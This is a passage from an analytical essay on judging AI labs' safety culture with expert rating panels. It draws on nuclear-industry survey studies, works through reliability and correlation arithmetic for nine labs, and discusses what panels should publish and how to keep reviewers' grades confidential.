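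No model can separate a rater's special knowledge of one lab from noise if she scores that lab only once. Suppose a former employee of lab X gives it a 2 while the other six raters give it a 4, and she scores the other eight labs much as they do. The basic model treats about 1.5 points of the gap as noise. A model that weights raters by consistency would also give her scores less weight for every lab, although she may be the only rater who knows how lab X treats people who object.

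If all the raters of lab X once worked there and score no other lab, a low average could mean a poor culture or harsh raters. V-Dem has found that experts tend to rate their own country more harshly than outsiders do, and that no other personal characteristic was consistently linked to ratings. Insiders may have stricter standards or know about problems that outsiders miss.

Vignettes can help separate these explanations. If the former employees also give lab V and the other invented labs lower marks than everyone else, their standards are stricter and the analyst should adjust for that. If they give only lab X lower marks, the cause is specific to lab X and could be inside knowledge or a grudge. The analyst then has to ask them what they saw and look for someone who can confirm it.

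## Using panel judgments as a criterion

Correcting for severity and questioning outliers makes a panel's ratings more trustworthy but also slow and expensive to produce. A ten-question staff survey is much cheaper. If its results closely followed a good panel's ratings, an insurer could rely on the survey in years when no panel meets. Counts of reported incidents might serve the same purpose. To test either substitute, an analyst would use the panel's ratings as a criterion, a measure she trusts enough to judge others against.

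The panel can also be wrong. If it disagrees with the survey, either may be poor, or they may be measuring different things. The panel can resolve the disagreement only if there was already good reason to trust it.

### What a criterion needs

Anyone who uses a panel as a criterion should know exactly what it claims to measure. Haber, in *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Versus Non-Nuclear Organization*, names defining safety culture and measuring it objectively as two main barriers to research. One way around the problem of definition is to study something narrower. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* covers only the "safety conscious work environment", in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and treats it as one component of safety culture. A panel's question can be narrowed in the same way, but this limits what its judgments can test.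 If a panel has judged only how a lab's managers respond to objections, its judgments can't be used to test a survey about workload.

The organisers also have to measure the panel's reliability. If two raters barely agree about the same labs, even a perfect survey can't match both sets of ratings.

Each rating also needs a range. Suppose a survey puts lab X at about 2.5 out of 5, and the panel gives it a 3. If the panel's 90% range runs from 2.2 to 3.8, the two results are compatible. If it runs from 2.9 to 3.1, at least one result is probably wrong.

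The panel's evidence must not include the measure being tested. If panelists read the survey results before rating the labs, a high correlation may show only that they believed the survey. A chemical industry study had a related problem. *Safety Culture: A Survey of the State-of-the-Art* (Sorensen, 2002) reports that Donald and Canter asked workers at ten plants about their attitudes to safety and their own accidents in the same questionnaire, and that nine of the ten attitude scales were linked to accident rates. But the accidents could explain the attitudes, because a worker who has just been hurt may think less of her managers.

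For AI labs, this condition is easiest to meet with a confidential survey, because the organisers can withhold the results until the panel has finished. It is harder to meet with incident counts, because everyone on a panel will already know about the Hugging Face break-in.

Finally, a second panel with different members should reach the same result, which the two groups in the malware workshop failed to do.

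### Culture surveys at American nuclear plants

The most thorough comparison of this kind comes from nuclear power. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey from the summer of 2010 that covered 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. The survey went to about 100 randomly chosen workers per site, and 2,876 people gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. They rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The paper compared each site's average rating with its safety record in 2010 and 2011.

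Some of those records came from inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who decide whether a problem they find has a wider cause, such as poor handling of known faults. Others came from plant equipment or accident logs. In the table, a negative correlation means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
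|---|---|---|
| Inspection findings with a wider cause | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Safety concerns reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The survey scores are therefore related to the measures. But the significant correlations account for only about 7% to 20% of the differences between sites, so a site's survey score is a poor predictor of how many shutdowns it will have.

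The choice of criterion also mattered a great deal. An analyst who had tested the survey only against injuries would have found no significant link in either year and might have abandoned the survey. Morrow and colleagues suggest that injury rates are less relevant to a plant's culture than the other measures. They may be right, but they could say so only because they had ten other measures to compare. A lab panel's organisers should likewise use more than one criterion.

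The 2010 figures cover the whole calendar year, including months before the survey. Staff at a plant that had just had an emergency shutdown may have rated its culture lower as a result. The 2011 figures are a fairer test, although long-standing problems at a plant could still cause both low morale and frequent shutdowns. The researchers say that the results can't show causation and may not apply to other industries. They also found no established threshold for a healthy culture, so the survey can be used to compare plants but not to determine whether a particular plant's culture is healthy.

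In the survey, workers gave an average of 6.54 out of 7 to statements about their own responsibility for safety, such as their duty to raise concerns, but these scores had little connection with plant performance. A lab that asks its engineers whether they feel responsible for safety will probably get similarly flattering answers, so it would learn more by asking what happened the last time someone objected.

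Averaging many employees' answers was essential for measuring a site's culture. Based on the study's figures, one employee's answers had a reliability of only about 0.06 as a measure of that culture, while the average of 46 employees' answers had a reliability of about 0.73. The site average was less reliable, at only about 0.5, for willingness to raise concerns, which is the quality closest to this panel's subject.

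### Ratings and observers before 2010

Earlier researchers had used the regulator's own judgments as a criterion. In 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC began rating plants in its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, which combined NRC staff's observations of each plant and its management. Plant owners complained throughout that the ratings were not objective, and Sorensen reports that the NRC eventually dropped them. Labs with poor ratings would surely make the same complaint about a panel.

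Sorensen also describes work at Pacific Northwest Laboratory which found that plants with more levels of management tended to have more hardware failures but complied better with regulations. Two analysts who each had only one of these measures would have confidently reached opposite conclusions about management layers.

In *Influence of Organizational Factors on Performance Reliability*, Haber, O'Brien and colleagues tried to measure organisations more directly. In 1989 they studied a fossil fuel plant and then the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, using interviews, a culture questionnaire and trained observers who followed managers. At Diablo Canyon, 516 of the 615 people who received the questionnaire completed it. Two observers watched 22 supervisors and managers, usually for ten half-hour periods each, and sorted their behaviour into 37 categories.

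By the end of their training, the observers agreed more than 80% of the time. Yet over the following months, one recorded an average of 22.5 behaviours per session and the other 13.9. Most of the gap came from conversations about the status of work, which one observer split into several behaviours and the other counted as one. Without those conversations, the averages were 9.9 and 7.9, still too far apart to be due to chance. A panel that measures its reliability only during training could have the same problem, so organisers should have raters mark some of the same vignettes again halfway through and at the end.

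In the Diablo Canyon questionnaire, departments differed in how hazardous they considered their work but gave safety equally high importance. Haber and colleagues read this as a sign of a uniform safety culture, but it could also mean that respondents knew which answer was expected. The researchers could not tell which, because they had not yet linked their measures to safety performance, and they listed that link among the unsettled questions.

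A later paper by Haber's group added a second nuclear plant, but the researchers had chosen both nuclear plants partly for their excellent safety records. Two good plants can't show whether a measure separates good plants from bad ones. A study of AI labs that volunteer for a confidential survey would have the same weakness.

*Organizational processes and nuclear power plant safety* used a method closer to a modern rating panel. It combined structured interviews with behaviourally anchored scales for 20 dimensions of an organisation, and pilot tests at two nuclear plants gave encouraging results. A Swedish study relied more on experts, who reduced 78 possible indicators to five, including the yearly rate of significant errors and the balance between repairs and preventive maintenance. Sorensen points out that expert judgment replaced nearly every step of the usual research. That includes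 checking the indicators against plants' records, so the validity of the Swedish list depends on the experts' judgment alone.

### The arithmetic for nine labs

Suppose a panel's raters have a single-rater reliability of 0.4, meaning that two raters' marks for the same labs typically correlate at 0.4. If *r* is this figure and *k* is the number of raters, the reliability of their average is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

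For seven raters, this is 2.8 / 3.4, or about 0.82.

When an analyst compares the panel with a survey, noise in both measures shrinks the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(panel's reliability × survey's reliability).

The table assumes a true correlation of 0.7 and a survey with a reliability of 0.75, similar to the nuclear one.

| Raters on the panel | Reliability of their average | Expected correlation with the survey |
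|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Going from one rater to seven helps a lot, but doubling the panel to 14 adds almost nothing. By then, the number of labs is a much bigger problem than the number of raters.

Suppose the analyst observes a correlation of 0.6 across nine labs. To find its 95% interval, she converts it with the formula ½ ln((1 + 0.6) / (1 − 0.6)), which gives 0.693. On this scale the standard error is 1/√(9 − 3), or 0.408, so the interval runs from −0.107 to 1.493. Converting back gives −0.11 to 0.90. The survey could therefore be an excellent substitute for the panel or be unrelated to it. With 63 sites, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.41 to 0.74.

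If the true correlation were 0.37, as strong as the link between the nuclear survey and shutdowns in 2010, a study of nine labs would have only about a 16% chance of finding a statistically significant result. An 80% chance would require about 55 labs. Morrow and colleagues describe a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations that had this problem. Its correlations between safety climate and accidents were in the expected direction, but none was significant.

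Analysts sometimes estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root in the formula above. This would raise 0.6 to 0.76, which looks stronger but is no more certain. The interval would run from −0.14 to 1.15, exceeding the maximum possible correlation of 1.

All of this assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that labs' actual cultures account for 25% of the variation in a rater's marks, their public image accounts for another 15%, and the rest is the rater's own noise. Two raters' marks still correlate at 0.4, and the average of seven still has a reliability of 0.82. But culture now explains only 51% of the variation in that average, and image explains 31%. If image and culture are unrelated, an indicator that perfectly tracked image would correlate with the panel's average at 0.56, about as well as the good survey in the table. Adding raters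 wouldn't fix this, because averaging reduces only the errors they don't share.

The panel's judgment is also only a proxy for the danger a lab poses. Sorensen notes that even in nuclear power, some investigators think researchers haven't done enough to justify using shutdowns and similar records as a proxy for safety. A survey can correlate with the panel's judgment, and that judgment with danger, without the survey correlating with danger. If the first two correlations are both 0.6, the correlation between the survey and danger could be anything from −0.28 to 1.

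### Which uses survive

Tracking one lab over time is the most promising use of panel judgments, because many errors cancel out when the same raters judge the same lab again. In the previous section's example, a typical mark had 0.6 points of noise on a five-point scale, and two labs had to differ by about 0.63 points before seven raters could distinguish them. Much of that noise may come from lasting opinions about a lab, such as one rater's distrust of its chief executive. If only about 0.33 points of the noise change from year to year, the same seven raters could detect a change of about 0.35 points in one lab. They would still need vignettes to check that their standards hadn't changed.

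EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, describes a contractor that used a survey this way. The contractor surveyed its staff in 2017 and again in 2020, found significant improvement in several question categories, and compared the results with its performance indicators. This is a sensible design for a single lab, but two surveys give only one change to compare, and an unrelated indicator would move in the same direction about half the time. A lab would need a series of surveys and panel ratings to show that the two agree more often than they would by chance.

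Panel judgments also work fairly well for flagging extreme labs. If labs' cultures follow a bell curve and raters share no errors, a lab whose panel average is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean has a more than 99% chance of having a worse culture than the average lab. The public-image problem described above lowers that chance to about 94%, which is still enough for an insurer to order an audit, but not to refuse cover without one.

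A lab that scores only 0.2 standard deviations below the mean has a 67% chance of being worse than average without shared errors, and a 58% chance with them. Nine labs make 36 pairs, and we should expect a panel with a reliability of 0.82 to put about five of these pairs in the wrong order. If public image influences the raters as in the example, the number rises to about nine.

Panel scores therefore can't support fine rankings. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, a difference too small for any panel of seven to establish. Only 0.23 points separated fifth place from seventh. The institute reports that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Keeping 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition makes the comparison fairer, and these moves may reflect real changes, but readers need to know how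 much the reviewers disagreed before they can tell. The institute could avoid much of the problem by sorting companies into three or four bands and marking those near a boundary.

The same limits apply when a survey is tested as a cheaper substitute for a panel. Nine labs are too few to establish that the survey is a good substitute, but a comparison across them can show that it is a bad one, for instance if the survey gives its highest score to a lab that two separate panels put far below the rest.

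### What a panel should publish

Readers can check a panel's claim to be a criterion only if it publishes more than its averages.

| What to publish | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| Every question in its final wording | Whether the panel and the survey cover the same thing |
| The evidence file, with summaries of confidential items | Whether the panel saw the survey or incident counts first |
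| Each expert's marks and probability distributions, without names | How reliable the panel is, and whether an average hides a split |
| The weights, next to the equal-weight answer | How much of the result comes from the weighting |
| Dissenters' reasons | Whether a lone expert knew something the others didn't |
| The result with each expert removed in turn | Whether one person decides the verdict |

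The last item takes almost no work and can change how a result looks. In the earlier example with three experts, lab X's chance of reaching the 70% benchmark under equal weights is 44% with the full panel, 64% without expert A, 18% without B and 50% without C. With performance weights, it is 8% with the full panel and 32% without A. A reader who saw only the 8% would not know how much it depended on A.

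Some practices from auditing would help too. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, reasoning and conclusions. They would give companies a formal chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the verdict. A culture panel could do this by sending each lab the evidence file before the raters see it. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between industry and audit roles. A strict waiting period would exclude recent employees, who may be the best-informed people available, so a culture panel should probably disclose their ties instead and publish the result with and without their ratings.

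Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A panel could do the same by stating in advance that a rating expires after a year, or sooner if the lab replaces its chief executive or dissolves its safety team.

### Confidential or anonymous grades

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, with good reason. A reviewer may depend on labs for research funding, access to models or jobs for her students. A former employee may fear a lawsuit. Reviewers who expect a lab to learn their grades may grade it more leniently, which would make the panel's average too high, however openly the organisers publish it.

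A lab might still identify reviewers after their names are removed from the grades. The institute names its seven reviewers, and they grade the domains closest to their expertise, so a lab might guess who gave it the only F for governance. A written reason could reveal its writer even more easily, especially if it mentions an event that few people witnessed.

But confidentiality also protects careless and biased reviewers, because outsiders can't calculate the panel's reliability or see how the results change when one reviewer is left out. Critics of the classical model could run such checks because Cooke and Goossens had shared the individual answers from the Delft panels.

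The institute's report already quotes reviewers without naming them, including one who called companies' retreat from earlier pledges a "moving goalpost". Releasing unsigned grades would be a modest further step, but the organisers would have to decide whether to link each reviewer's grades across labs. If reviewer 4 keeps the same number throughout, analysts can estimate how harsh she is, but a lab can also use the pattern of her grades to work out who she is. Shuffling the numbers for each lab makes her much harder to identify, but then nobody can correct for her harshness.

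A panel could publish its grades in shuffled order and give an independent statistician a version that shows which grades came from the same reviewer. The statistician would sign a confidentiality agreement, check the calculations, and publish the panel's reliability and the results leaving out each reviewer in turn. Those results could expose a reviewer, so the statistician should list them from lowest to highest without reviewer numbers. Reviewers should agree to these terms before they see any evidence, and any reviewer whose reasons would identify them should be able to approve a paraphrase. If a panel is so small that even this would reveal who said what, the organisers should recruit more people before they offer its ratings as a criterion for anything else.
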